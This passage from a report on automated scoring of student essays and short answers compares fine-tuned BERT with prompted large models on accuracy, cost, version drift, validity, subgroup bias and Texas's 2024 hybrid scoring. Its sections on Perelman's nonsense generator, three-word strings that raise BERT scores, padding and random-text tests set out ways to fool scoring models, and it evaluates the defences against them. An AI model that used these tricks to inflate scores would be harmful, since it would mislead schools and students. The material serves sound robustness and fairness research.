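BERT was closer to the expert than any prompted model, and most of its advantage was on middling answers. On those, the GPT models given ten examples got about two and a half categories wrong, twice as many as BERT and about nine times as many as the second expert. The second expert was nearly as consistent on middling answers as on the rest, so these answers aren't impossible to score. The GPT models did better than BERT on nearly perfect answers.

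Claude Opus 4.5 was the best prompted model on the smoking item and by far the worst on the anaemia item, although the two items share a rubric. A programme that tested it only on the smoking item would have greatly overestimated its performance on the anaemia item.

Several features of the design favour BERT. The expert who scored the test answers had also scored most of the training answers, so BERT could learn that expert's scoring habits. The prompts were originally written for GPT-4o, which may be why GPT-5.2 did no better. Stronger models than these three were available by the end of 2026, and a newer one might close some of the gap. With about 14 answers per item at each quality level, small differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

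The researchers suggest letting a prompted model score the clearly right and clearly wrong answers and sending the middling ones to raters. Their results don't fully support this, because they grouped answers by the expert's score, which a programme wouldn't have. The programme would need to know how often an answer that the model scores 10 deserves a 10, and a model that scores middling answers too high could give many of them a 10.

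### Items with few scored responses

BERT's advantage depends on having training data for the item. Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026), in *ALICE*, tested scoring on items without such data, using about 16,600 German answers from school science and mathematics. They fine-tuned pooled models on 90 items, with about 120 answers per item, and held out 22 others. GPT-5-mini scored those 22 items from a prompt with no scored answers.

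The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the possible scores, so rare scores count as much as common ones. The BERT columns show results for the better of two multilingual successors to BERT, each with its best input format.

| What the model scored | BERT-type model, items in training | BERT-type model, new items | Prompted GPT-5-mini, new items |
|---|---|---|---|
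| Overall correctness | 72 | 62 | 66 |
| Use of scientific concepts | 70 | 54 | 60 |
| Reasoning skills | 71 | 61 | 60 |

On new items, the prompted model was ahead on two of the three tasks and about level on the third. Its performance depended heavily on the rubric. GPT-5-mini reached 43 for overall correctness when the prompt gave only the names of the scores, such as "partially correct", and 64 when it included the rubric's description of each score. The best model on new items was still a fine-tuned version of Llama with 3 billion weights, which compared each answer with each rubric description and reached 70.

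Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TeachGrade*, tried to get more out of a small number of scored answers. Their system uses 20 per task and changes no weights:

1. A language model studies the 20 answers and writes rules for how the teacher awards credit, along with a library of scored steps from those answers.
2. For a new answer, the model makes a rough judgement of how complete each step is.
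3. The program retrieves up to six steps from the library with similar content and a similar level of completeness.
4. The model scores the whole answer again, using the rules and the retrieved steps but not its own rough scores.

On 3,829 Chinese exam answers in 12 tasks, the system reached an average QWK of 0.85, compared with 0.75 when the same model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) scored the answers directly. Results ranged from 0.65 on geography short answers to 0.97 on Chinese fill-in-the-blank items. On a set of mathematics answers, increasing the number of scored answers from 20 to 30 or 40 did not help, whereas fine-tuned models usually keep improving well beyond that point.

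Yan and colleagues ran TeachGrade on the ASAP short answers, where its average QWK was 0.55 against the first rater's scores and 0.53 against the second's. They did not compare it with a fine-tuned model, but in Bexte and colleagues' experiment on the same ten items, BERT reached 0.37 with 60 scored answers per item and 0.75 with most of the roughly 2,000 available. The test answers differed, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that TeachGrade would agree with human raters better than BERT trained on 60 answers per item, and worse than BERT trained on well under 2,000.

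Prompting can do much better on some subjects. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* reports a QWK of 0.951 for GPT-5 on mathematics items from the Massachusetts state test, and less consistent results in English. The prompt contained the item, the official rubric and sample responses at different scores. Mathematics responses may be easier to score partly because more of them are clearly right or wrong.

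### Fourteen data sets in one benchmark

*S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combined 14 collections of essays and short answers into one benchmark and scored them with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, using six prompt styles for each model. Average QWK was about 0.42 to 0.43 for essays and 0.34 to 0.43 for short answers, far below the usual threshold of 0.70, which shows that simple prompting can be unreliable. The best style generally combined five scored examples with written scoring principles. The benchmark results include no fine-tuned BERT, so they don't show whether training would have done better on the same data.

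All three models had a QWK of about 0.94 to 0.95 on the ASAP essays when given five examples, which looks too good because Uto put the limit for a perfect model at 0.926. The likely reason is that the benchmark calculates a single QWK for eight items whose scales run from 0–3 to 0–60. If half the essays belonged to an item with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.7, and half to an item with an average of 37 and a standard deviation of 6, a program that gave every essay its item's average would have a QWK of 0.97, even though its scores wouldn't distinguish good essays from bad ones on either item.

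This also weakens the benchmark's evidence on stability. Seuti and Ray Choudhury drew three sets of five examples and found that QWK had a standard deviation of only 0.005 to 0.011, but they ran this test on the ASAP essays. If knowing each item's scale is enough for a high QWK, changing the examples would hardly affect it.

### When the provider changes the model

A programme that fine-tunes BERT keeps the model and decides when to replace it, whereas companies that sell access to large models update them and eventually withdraw them.

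Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much scores change between model versions. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000, using the official rubric without scored examples. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, the average score changed by more than chance would explain. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133 points, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. The 133-point drop is 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, about five times the usual limit of 0.15 for SMD. If a school made that switch between two years, its scores would fall steeply even if its students wrote equally well. One of the twelve models became unavailable during the study.

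*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found a similar effect when large language models reviewed scientific papers. The share of papers accepted fell by more than 50 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus, and also between two versions of Gemini.

A programme can check for such shifts by saving the old version's scores on a fixed set of essays, scoring the same essays with the new version and comparing the averages. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, and the smallest, of 19 points, needed about 100. If the essays also have human scores, the programme can correct the average. With 100 human-scored essays, this reduced the models' typical error from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came from disagreements about individual essays, which a single correction for all essays can't fix.

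The programme also needs to know which model version it is using. Yan and colleagues requested their model as "deepseek-chat", a name that DeepSeek can assign to different models over time, so their records don't show exactly which model handled each request.

Scores can also vary without any update. Providers usually let developers reduce the randomness in a model's output, and Sunkavalli found that doing so removed 38 to 100 percent of the variation between repeated scorings. Averaging repeated scores makes them more consistent but doesn't remove a model's tendency to be harsh or generous. Earlier responses in the same conversation can also affect a score, according to *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), so a programme should start a new conversation for each response.

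### Privacy of student work

BERT is small enough for a testing programme to run on its own computers, whereas prompting a commercial model means sending every student response to another company. Shermis (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses*, notes that some organisations discourage or prohibit scoring by large language models because test takers' writing might be used to train the models.

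A programme can avoid both this and unannounced updates by prompting a model that it runs itself. Yan and colleagues repeated their Chinese exam experiment with a local copy of Qwen3.8-27B and got an average QWK of 0.85, about the same as with DeepSeek's model. But Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion weights, about 250 times as many as BERT-base, so it needs much more expensive hardware. Fine-tuning a commercial model doesn't solve the problem because OpenAI, as Walsh and colleagues point out, doesn't let customers download the fine-tuned model.

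### When training responses are worth their cost

Prompting removes the need for a training set, but a programme still has to show that the model agrees with raters on each item. This takes 500 double-scored responses, the same as for BERT, or 1,000 for a reliable PRMSE. The programme also needs a validation set for choosing among prompts.

Prompting doesn't need the 800 training readings in the earlier example's ordinary BERT plan, and it can take its few examples from the 200 validation responses. At one minute each, skipping those 800 readings saves about 13 hours of rater time, or $160 to $200 per item.

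However, a programme has to pay to run a large model on every response. The biology study spent about $1,000 on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to score 304 answers, or $1.64 per answer per model, which would pay a rater for about seven minutes. This cost was unusually high because each model scored every answer with ten prompts, three times each. TeachGrade used about 18,000 input tokens and 1,100 output tokens per answer, which would cost 2.4 cents at an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

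| Cost of prompting per response | Responses at which it uses up the $160 to $200 saved |
|---|---|
| $1.64 (biology study) | about 100 to 120 |
| 2.4 cents (TeachGrade, assumed prices) | about 6,700 to 8,300 |

BERT costs far less to run than a prompted large language model because it produces a score in one pass instead of generating text token by token. For a state test with 50,000 responses per item, this saving makes training responses worth collecting even if prompting is equally accurate. The case for collecting them is stronger if prompting is less accurate on middling answers, as in the biology study.

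The case for prompting is strongest where each item has few responses or a programme introduces many items at once. A teacher with 150 students will never have 800 scored responses to train on. A large model can also explain its score, which BERT can't, and the Massachusetts study found that teachers and students accepted the model's written feedback more readily than its numerical scores. Prompting also suits essays, because the 800 readings needed for training would take 133 hours at ten minutes each.

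A programme can test a prompted model before deciding whether to fine-tune BERT. It can score the 200 validation responses, try several prompts on them and compare the best result with the agreement it needs, checking middling answers separately. If the prompted model falls short, the same 200 responses can go towards fine-tuning BERT, and the programme has lost little except the cost of running the prompts.

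## Whether agreement with raters makes the scores valid

Researchers compare fine-tuned BERT with prompted models by how well each agrees with raters, but a school or college also needs to know whether a score supports the conclusions people draw from it. Test theorists call this validity. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional bodies, treat it as a property of how people interpret and use scores rather than of the test itself. The same machine score might be valid for showing a teacher which students have misunderstood condensation but not for deciding who repeats the year.

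### From the answer to the decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed treating validity as an argument with several steps, each needing its own evidence. Suppose a student gets 2 points on the condensation item, and the school uses a test of similar items to choose students for an advanced science class.

| Link | What it claims about the student | What agreement with raters adds |
|---|---|---|
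| Scoring | The answer deserves 2 points under the rubric | Direct evidence, if the raters applied the rubric well |
| Generalisation | The student would do about as well on other such items, or on another day | Little, because this depends mainly on the number and choice of items |
| Extrapolation | The student understands evaporation and condensation outside the test | Nothing beyond what the raters' own scores can show |
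| Decision | The student belongs in the advanced class | Nothing, because this needs evidence about how admitted students get on |

Agreement can help with the last three links indirectly. If machine scores were interchangeable with raters' scores, any evidence that the raters' scores predict later success would also apply to the machine's. But there must first be such evidence for the raters' scores. Agreement between raters is only one of eight kinds of evidence that Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang of ETS list and that ETS summarises in its guidance. The others include evidence that the rubric covers the whole skill, that raters score unusual answers correctly, and that scores on one item predict scores on others.

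The machine's scores must also measure the same thing as the raters' scores, and a high correlation doesn't show that they do. ETS points out that reading and mathematics scores often correlate strongly, although they measure different skills.

In *Building Robust Content Scoring Models for Student Explanations*, Bradford, Linn and colleagues (2024) trained BERT-type models on two versions of an item that asks whether an environmental hazard, either asthma or urban heat, affects everyone equally. They tested the models on 100 new responses to each version. When scoring science content, a model trained on 548 urban-heat responses had a QWK of 0.75 on new responses about heat but 0.55 on responses about asthma. A model can therefore agree well with raters on responses from new classes but less well on responses to a closely related item.

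### Scores that rest on surface features

Even the scoring link can fail when agreement is high. Like Page's early program, a fine-tuned BERT can rely on qualities that merely accompany good writing. For example, a model that ignored organisation could still match raters' organisation scores if well-organised essays were also long, with a wide vocabulary and few errors.

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, tested whether agreement with raters makes scores valid by damaging essays in ways that ought to lower their scores. They used 100 essays for each of the eight ASAP items and a scorer that was built on BERT's vectors and had an average QWK of 0.74. They estimated how much each word contributed to the score, then deleted the words that contributed least. With a quarter of the words gone, QWK was still at least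 95 percent of its original value.

Shuffling the sentences changed the BERT scorer's scores by about 3 percent, and shuffling the words had a similar effect. Across the three models tested, almost half of the scores that changed went up, even though two experienced raters who compared a sample of the altered essays with the originals agreed that the scores should fall.

The deletion test somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it removes the words the model uses least. The shuffling test is harder to dismiss, since essay rubrics usually reward organisation and a shuffled essay has none. Singla and colleagues tested a scorer that used BERT without fine-tuning. They report that fine-tuning made no significant difference to its results, but they don't say whether it changed how shuffling affected the scores.

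Content scoring has a similar weakness. Giving BERT the NAEP reading passages did not raise its QWK, so Fernandez and colleagues concluded that their model judges whether a response is appropriate for the item without mastering reading comprehension. They also examined 100 wrongly scored responses to an item about a merchant's character. Some wrong answers scored too high because they imitated the structure of correct ones, and others described a different character in the story.

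### Perelman's criticism

Les Perelman, who directed a writing programme at MIT, was the best-known critic of machine scoring. In 2005, Perelman examined essays from the SAT, a US college admission test, and found that longer essays got higher scores and that factual errors did not lower scores. In 2014, Perelman and students from MIT and Harvard wrote a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of obscure words. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) reports that ETS's e-rater consistently gave these essays 5 or 6 points out of 6. Perelman argued that a program that can't distinguish nonsense from clear prose isn't measuring writing. Perelman's reports for an Australian teachers' union helped persuade the country's education ministers to reject machine scoring of the national writing test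 in 2018.

There are several replies to this criticism. People scored the SAT essays, so the preference for length came from the raters. Students can't bring a nonsense generator into an exam, and if a rater also reads every essay, the rater will notice nonsense. Singla and colleagues found no evidence that difficult vocabulary earns extra credit. In their models, obscure words such as "legerdemain" lowered the score and common words such as "celebration" raised it.

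That result concerns why nonsense scores well and doesn't show that it scores badly. The other replies are weaker when the machine scores alone. Students can pad essays without a generator, and Kabra and colleagues found that adding unrelated material raised scores on average. Padding could also make published agreement figures out of date, because developers measure agreement on responses that students mostly wrote for human readers. If teachers learn and teach what raises the machine's score, length will become a poorer guide to quality and those figures will no longer apply.

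### How often nonsense earns credit

Kabra and colleagues tested five models trained on the ASAP essays with nonsense essays from Perelman's generator. One model, which combined BERT's sentence vectors with hand-built features, gave the nonsense essays an average score 87 to 97 percent of the way up the scale on every item, for example 53 points out of 60 on the longest item. The best of the five on this test, a recurrent network, placed them 20 to 40 percent of the way up. All five scored the nonsense above the minimum, though by different amounts.

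Singla and colleagues searched for short strings of words that would change the score of any essay. Adding three words raised BERT's score for 46 to 89 percent of essays, depending on the item, and adding 20 words raised it for 61 to 95 percent. They write in their summary that a few words change the score of about 95 percent of essays, but BERT reached that rate only where the strings worked best. Finding the strings requires access to the model's internal calculations, which test takers don't have, but one leaked string would work for many students, and often on other items too.

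Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, generated 25,000 nonsense responses to the ASAP short-answer items, ranging from random letters to shuffled versions of real answers. A word- and character-based model gave at least partial credit to about 23 percent of them, and a recurrent network to about 47 percent. The network agreed better with raters on real answers, with a QWK of 0.77 against 0.67, so a developer choosing between them by QWK would have picked the model that gave credit to more nonsense.

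*A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems* (Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which transformers, the family of models that includes BERT, accepted wrong answers that the researchers had merely repeated or padded with adjectives and adverbs.

Their experiment shows how the number of scored responses affects the problem. They trained word- and character-based models on three ASAP short-answer items, using either 300 scored answers per item or all the answers available. They then gave each model strings of words drawn at random from general English texts.

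| ASAP item | Scored answers | QWK on real answers | Nonsense given a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.56 | 100% |
| 2 | 300 | 0.35 | 0% |
| 10 | 300 | 0.56 | 0% |
| 1 | 2,229 | 0.73 | 100% |
| 2 | 1,704 | 0.49 | 100% |
| 10 | 2,186 | 0.65 | 15–18% |

When trained on 300 answers, the models for items 1 and 10 had the same QWK, but the item 1 model rejected all the nonsense answers and the item 10 model accepted all of them. The item 10 model even gave credit to answers in German, French and Spanish. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues suspect that its training data had too few zeros, since only 51 of the 300 answers had a score of 0. More training data fixed the problem for item 2 but not for item 10.

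A programme can run this check on every item without using any rater time, because random text should always get the minimum score.

### What the defences cost

Retraining on altered responses has had mixed results. When Kabra and colleagues added altered essays to the training data, lowering their scores by as much as people had, the models improved only marginally. Ding and colleagues had more success with their word- and character-based model. Adding 1,000 shuffled answers to its training data made it reject most of the nonsense answers, and reduced accuracy on real answers less than their other changes to the model did. Researchers are still working on the approach. *Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring* (2024), for example, alters whole phrases.

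The alternative is to detect suspicious responses before scoring them. *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) uses one model for both jobs. The model detects off-topic responses by measuring how far a response's vector lies from those of normal responses, which worked well on generated nonsense and on essays with irrelevant middle paragraphs.

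Singla and colleagues trained a detector for their added words that was right 94 percent of the time on test sets in which half the essays were altered, but real exams contain far fewer altered essays. On one item, the detector caught 99 percent of altered essays, but 16 percent of the essays it flagged were normal. Because half the test essays were altered, this means it flagged about 19 percent of the normal ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 exam essays were altered, it would flag 99 of them and about 1,870 normal ones, so 95 percent of the flagged essays would be normal. On the two other items reported in detail, it flagged about 4 and 11 percent of normal essays.

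Ding and colleagues tried a filter that rejects answers with too many non-words. It rejected much of the nonsense but also 3.6 percent of real answers, which would be 1,800 out of 50,000. The real answers it rejected come from the students with the worst spelling, on items where raters are supposed to ignore spelling. A filter based on how probable the words were did worse and rejected more than half of the real answers.

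### Unusual answers that deserve credit

A model can also give low scores to students who know the material but explain it in an unexpected way. Suppose a student answers the condensation item like this: "Same as my glasses fogging up when I come in from the snow. The room has water in it as a gas and it can't stay gas next to something that cold." A rater would give it 2 points, but a model trained on a few hundred answers may score it lower if none of them mentioned glasses or snow.

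The table gives the chance that a random training set contains no example of a particular correct approach. This chance grows quickly as the training set shrinks.

| Training responses | If 1 student in 100 uses the approach | If 1 student in 500 uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 300 | 5% | 55% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 14% |

One example is rarely enough to learn from, so these figures understate the problem. Pre-training reduces it somewhat, but mainly for new wording.

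Fernandez and colleagues list infrequent correct answers among their five main types of error, even though they had thousands of training responses per item. *Automated Scoring of Teachers’ Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2020) describes a similar conclusion from Shermis's 2015 comparison of eight engines on the ASAP short answers. QWK averaged 0.89 between raters and 0.72 for the engines. Shermis attributed the gap to the many ways of phrasing a correct answer, which people recognise easily and engines can miss.

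These errors, like errors on rare scores, barely lower QWK. If 1 percent of students gave unusual answers worth 2 points and the model gave all of them 0, QWK would fall by only about 0.03 on an item with three equally common scores. Among 50,000 students, 500 would lose both points.

### Groups of test takers

If most of the students the model scores wrongly belong to one group, the scoring may be unfair. The usual check is to calculate SMD separately for each group, using that group's own averages and standard deviation.

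Suppose 1,000 students answer the condensation item, and 100 of them are still learning English. In both groups, raters give 30 percent of students a 0, 40 percent a 1 and 30 percent a 2. The machine scores 25 of the English learners one point too low and none too high. Among the other 900 students, it scores 75 one point too high and 50 one point too low. All its other scores match the raters'.

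| | Students | Mean human score | Mean machine score | QWK | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 100 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.79 | −0.32 |
| Other students | 900 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| All students | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

A quarter of the English learners lost a point, but only their SMD reflects this. The overall figures look excellent, and even the QWK for English learners is well above the usual threshold of 0.70.

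A small test set may miss a gap between human and machine scores for a small group of students. If 5 percent of students are English learners, a random test set of 500 includes about 25 of them, and the margin of error on their SMD is about ±0.22. Reducing it to ±0.10 takes about 125 English learners, or 2,500 randomly chosen test responses. ETS suggests including more responses from small groups, which requires far fewer responses in total, as long as the analysis accounts for the oversampling.

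Real engines have shown gaps of this size. *Automated Scoring of Teachers’ Pedagogical Content Knowledge* summarises a 2012 study by Bridgeman and colleagues of 132,347 essays from the GRE, a graduate admission test, and TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. E-rater scored Chinese speakers 0.21 standard deviations higher than raters did, but it scored Arabic speakers 0.19 lower, African American men 0.22 lower and African American women 0.18 lower. These gaps appeared even though e-rater's scores correlated with raters' scores at 0.75 to 0.81 within the gender and ethnic groups, compared with 0.66 to 0.76 between raters.

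E-rater is not a transformer, and the evidence on transformers is mixed. Fernandez and colleagues compared their BERT model's average error across nine gender and ethnic groups on one NAEP question that both grades answered. The model scored nearly every group slightly too high, except Pacific Islander and American Indian students in grade 4, perhaps because the training data included few of them. The researchers judged the gaps acceptable. But when a model scores most groups too high, a group that it scores correctly or too low is put at a disadvantage, so the differences between groups' errors matter more than any one group's error.

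*Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) compared nine scoring methods for bias between groups of students, including English learners and racial groups. On three essay items, group membership explained at most about 8 percent of the variation in the errors of two BERT-based models and up to 32 percent of the variation in the errors of a recurrent network.

Two later results are less reassuring. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* reports that its models matched the reference scores much better than human raters did, but that their subgroup SMDs were higher than the researchers had expected. The researchers were particularly concerned about English learners and suggested adjusting the cut-off points between scores. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which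 Liu, Qi and Lu tested a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 880 TOEFL essays, 220 from each of four language groups. The model scored all four groups more leniently than raters did, especially German speakers, and met ETS's thresholds only for Spanish speakers.

*Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (Fan, 2026) found that DeBERTa and RoBERTa scored skilled second-language writers too low. Fan attributes this to the models treating surface grammatical errors as signs of a weak essay, which in effect caps these writers' scores. Training on matched pairs of essays, which taught the models to treat second-language writers' essays like other essays of similar quality, cut the bias by 39.9 percent.

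*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), however, found no overall bias by gender, task or language of use in essays from a French certification exam. Small biases by task and language appeared only on essays whose raters agreed weakly, and the task bias appeared in only one of ten models. Together, these studies suggest that bias depends on the item, the model and the group, so a programme can't rely on another programme's finding of no bias.

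### Bias that the model learns from raters

Subgroup SMD compares machine scores with raters' scores, so it can't detect a bias they share. Suppose raters take an average of 0.25 points off English learners' answers to the condensation item because of grammar, which isn't part of the rubric. A model that learned this bias would have an SMD close to 0 for English learners even though its scores were unfair to them.

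Models closely reproduce raters' habits. In a 2018 experiment, also described in *Automated Scoring of Teachers’ Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, Wind and colleagues trained the Intelligent Essay Assessor on scores with different kinds of rater error, using 400 essays by middle school students. The raters' average scores ranged from 1.75 to 2.76 depending on how severe they were, and the engine's averages ranged from 1.75 to 2.75.

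To detect a shared bias, a programme needs evidence from outside the scoring process. It could have raters score corrected copies of English learners' answers and compare the results with the original scores. It could also check whether students with the same multiple-choice science scores but different first languages get different scores on their written answers. The second check is less conclusive because writing in a second language may itself make it harder for students to show what they know.

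### Raters as the comparison

Much of this criticism also applies to human raters. ETS warns that raters' personal experiences and beliefs can bias their scores and that their standards can drift, for example as they gain experience. Because a model scores consistently, a testing programme can use it to detect drift among its raters. If the programme finds a bias in the model, it can correct the model and re-score every response overnight, whereas correcting a bias in raters means retraining them and having every response read again.

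Raters don't always catch altered responses either. In a survey by Kabra and colleagues, 200 people scored essays altered by, for example, shuffling sentences or adding song lyrics. According to the paper's text, every participant scored the altered versions lower, but in its table, 3 to 15 percent scored them higher, depending on the alteration. Still, 69 to 92 percent lowered the score, typically by about 30 percent.

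The fair comparison is therefore between a machine's errors and raters' errors. ETS points out that if a programme assigns responses to raters at random, differences between raters can be related to the test taker's background only by chance. A machine's scores, however, can differ from raters' scores in ways that are systematically related to background.

This matters more as a test gets longer. Suppose a student answers ten items like the condensation item, and a different rater scores each one. If the rater error variance is 0.13 per item, as in the earlier PRMSE example, the errors partly cancel out and leave a typical error of about 1.1 points in a total of 20. If a machine scores all ten items and gives English learners an average of 0.25 points too few on each, as in the example above, their totals are 2.5 points too low on average. For a school with 100 English learners, the raters'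 random errors would change the group's average total by only about 0.1 points, but the machine's error would still lower it by 2.5.

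## Machine scores in high-stakes tests

Many students see only their total score or whether they passed, so a scoring error does the most damage when it moves a student across the pass mark.

### From item errors to pass decisions

On a test of ten items like the condensation item, worth 2 points each, random errors partly cancel out, while a constant bias adds up. If the machine's errors on different items are independent, the error variance of 0.22 per item from the PRMSE example gives a typical error of √(10 × 0.22) ≈ 1.5 points in the total of 20.

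If a machine scores every item on a ten-item test 0.1 points too low on average, it lowers total scores by an average of 1 point. On a single item, that bias is a standardized mean difference (SMD) of −0.13, which is within the usual limit of 0.15.

The table shows how this affects pass decisions if students' true totals have a standard deviation of 4 points and the pass mark equals the average. The raters' error variance is 0.13 per item, and a different rater scores each item.

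| | One rater per item | Machine, no bias | Machine, 0.1 too harsh per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing with a true total 1 point above the mark | 19% | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of failing with a true total 2 points above | 4% | 9% | 25% |
| Students wrongly failed, out of 10,000 | 440 | 570 | 1,140 |
| Students wrongly passed, out of 10,000 | 440 | 570 | 210 |

The bias raises the number of wrong decisions by only about a fifth, but it doubles the number of students who fail when they should have passed.

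It is also optimistic to assume that scoring errors on different items are independent. The machine may score a student who explains things in an unusual way too low on several items. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.1, the typical error in the total rises from 1.5 to 2.0 points. Multiple-choice items reduce the effect because their points have no scoring error of this kind.

### Sending doubtful responses to people

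Hybrid scoring gives raters the responses that the machine is most likely to get wrong. It usually works like this:

1. The model scores every response and gives a probability for the score it chose.
2. If the probability is at or above a threshold, the machine's score stands.
3. If it is below the threshold, a rater scores the response without seeing the machine's score, and the rater's score counts.
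4. Raters also score a random sample of all responses, as a check on the machine.

The programme chooses the threshold by checking how often the model matched the raters on validation responses, of which it might have 1,000 for one item.

| Model's probability | Responses | Average probability | Matched the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 450 | 0.98 | 437 (97%) |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 250 | 0.88 | 210 (84%) |
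| 0.60 to 0.80 | 180 | 0.70 | 117 (65%) |
| Below 0.60 | 120 | 0.52 | 60 (50%) |

Each possible threshold then has a price in readings and a remaining error rate.

| Threshold | Share the machine scores | Disagreements with raters that remain | Rate among machine-scored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 176 | 17.6% |
| 0.60 | 88% | 116 | 13.2% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 53 | 7.6% |
| 0.95 | 45% | 13 | 2.9% |

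The first 120 readings remove 60 disagreements, or one for every two readings. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 takes about three readings per disagreement removed, and raising it to 0.95 takes about six.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it agrees with raters, so a calibrated model agrees with them on 90 percent of the responses to which it gives a probability of 0.90. The model in the example is slightly overconfident because it matched raters on 84 percent of responses where its average probability was 0.88. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's outputs by a constant before the softmax. In the earlier example with outputs of −0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, dividing by 2 lowers the top probability from 0.69 to 0.53 without changing the predicted score. The developer chooses the constant that makes the probabilities best fit the validation responses.

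Small training sets make the probabilities less trustworthy. Once a model scores all its training responses correctly, further training can still lower its loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 1, and a model with few training responses reaches that stage easily. The programme also has too little data to check the probabilities. With 200 validation responses instead of 1,000, the band from 0.80 to 0.95 would contain about 50, and a match rate of 84 percent would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

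A high probability also doesn't guarantee a correct score for responses unlike anything in the training set, such as the nonsense that some models give credit. Hybrid systems therefore need separate rules for unusual responses.

### Texas in 2024

In spring 2024, Texas used hybrid scoring for 9.7 million responses to 24 reading and writing items on its state tests (STAAR). Sixteen items were short answers worth 1 or 2 points, and eight were essays. The scoring engine, from Cambium Assessment, combines measures of writing quality with features that represent meaning. The Texas Education Agency doesn't describe the engine as a fine-tuned BERT model, so the results are better evidence about hybrid scoring than about BERT.

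Cambium first trained a model for each item on responses from earlier field tests. It then retrained each model using 2,515 to 23,129 human-scored responses per item from the live test. It used 70 percent of these for training, 15 percent for combining two models into one, and 15 percent for testing.

Responses took one of four routes to a human score or an automatic zero.

- Blank responses, refusals such as "I don't know", essays of eight words or fewer and essays copied mostly from the passage got a zero with no human reading. This applied to about 10 percent of essays, and to nearly 16 percent in grade 3.
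- About 10 percent of responses went to raters at random.
- Responses with many unfamiliar words, or with odd combinations of machine scores, went to expert raters.
- Responses in the lowest 10 percent for confidence went to raters.

The confidence figure came from a separate statistical model that predicted whether the engine's score would match the final human score. Cambium fitted this model to the same 15 percent of responses it held out for testing, only 376 responses for the grade 10 essay. People scored 28.2 percent of responses instead of the planned 25 percent because the original and retrained models each flagged responses.

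Sending raters the 10 percent of answers with the lowest confidence fixes their workload but lets the error rate vary between items. On one grade 9 item, raters read 75,321 low-confidence answers and gave 95 percent of them the same score as the engine. On one grade 7 item, they agreed with the engine on only 56 percent of the low-confidence answers. A threshold based on a calibrated probability would have sent raters fewer answers from the grade 9 item and more from the grade 7 item.

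The table gives averages for the 16 short-answer items.

| | Two raters | Engine and raters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement, random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| QWK, random sample | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Exact agreement, low-confidence responses | 78.9% | 72.5% |
| QWK, low-confidence responses | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The confidence figure evidently identified responses that the engine scored poorly. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that low-confidence answers accounted for more than a third of the cases where the engine's score differed from a rater's. On the short answers that the engine scored alone, its score would still have differed from a rater's about 10 percent of the time. Raters also disagreed with each other more often on the low-confidence answers, so when one of these answers is sent to a single person, that person's score is also somewhat doubtful.

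For essays, the human score for each trait was the sum of two raters' scores. The engine's quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) with those sums was 0.81 to 0.92, above the 0.70 threshold, but its scores differed from the sums by two or more points on 7 to 13 percent of essays, depending on the item and trait.

Every item met the state's criteria on the random sample, but that sample is a weak test because it includes the responses on which Cambium retrained the models. On the held-out responses, one grade 10 item missed the criterion for exact agreement. The engine was 7.1 points below the raters, and the limit was 5.25. On the full random sample the gap was 4.6 points, so the item passed. The held-out responses are also an imperfect test, since they were mostly ones on which two raters had agreed.

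The engine's average scores were close to the raters' on most items. The largest gap on a short answer was on a 2-point grade 3 item, where the engine averaged 0.91 and the raters 0.81. The SMD of 0.13 was within the state's limit, although the engine's bias toward higher scores was as large as the bias in the ten-item example.

The agency also compared results for female, male, Black, Latino, White and economically disadvantaged students, and for English learners. Average SMDs for these groups ranged from −0.05 to 0.03. The same grade 10 item missed the exact-agreement criterion for male students and English learners, but every other item met all the criteria for every group. The comparison didn't include students with disabilities, and it can't detect a bias that the engine shares with the raters.

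### Zeros, rescoring and a lawsuit

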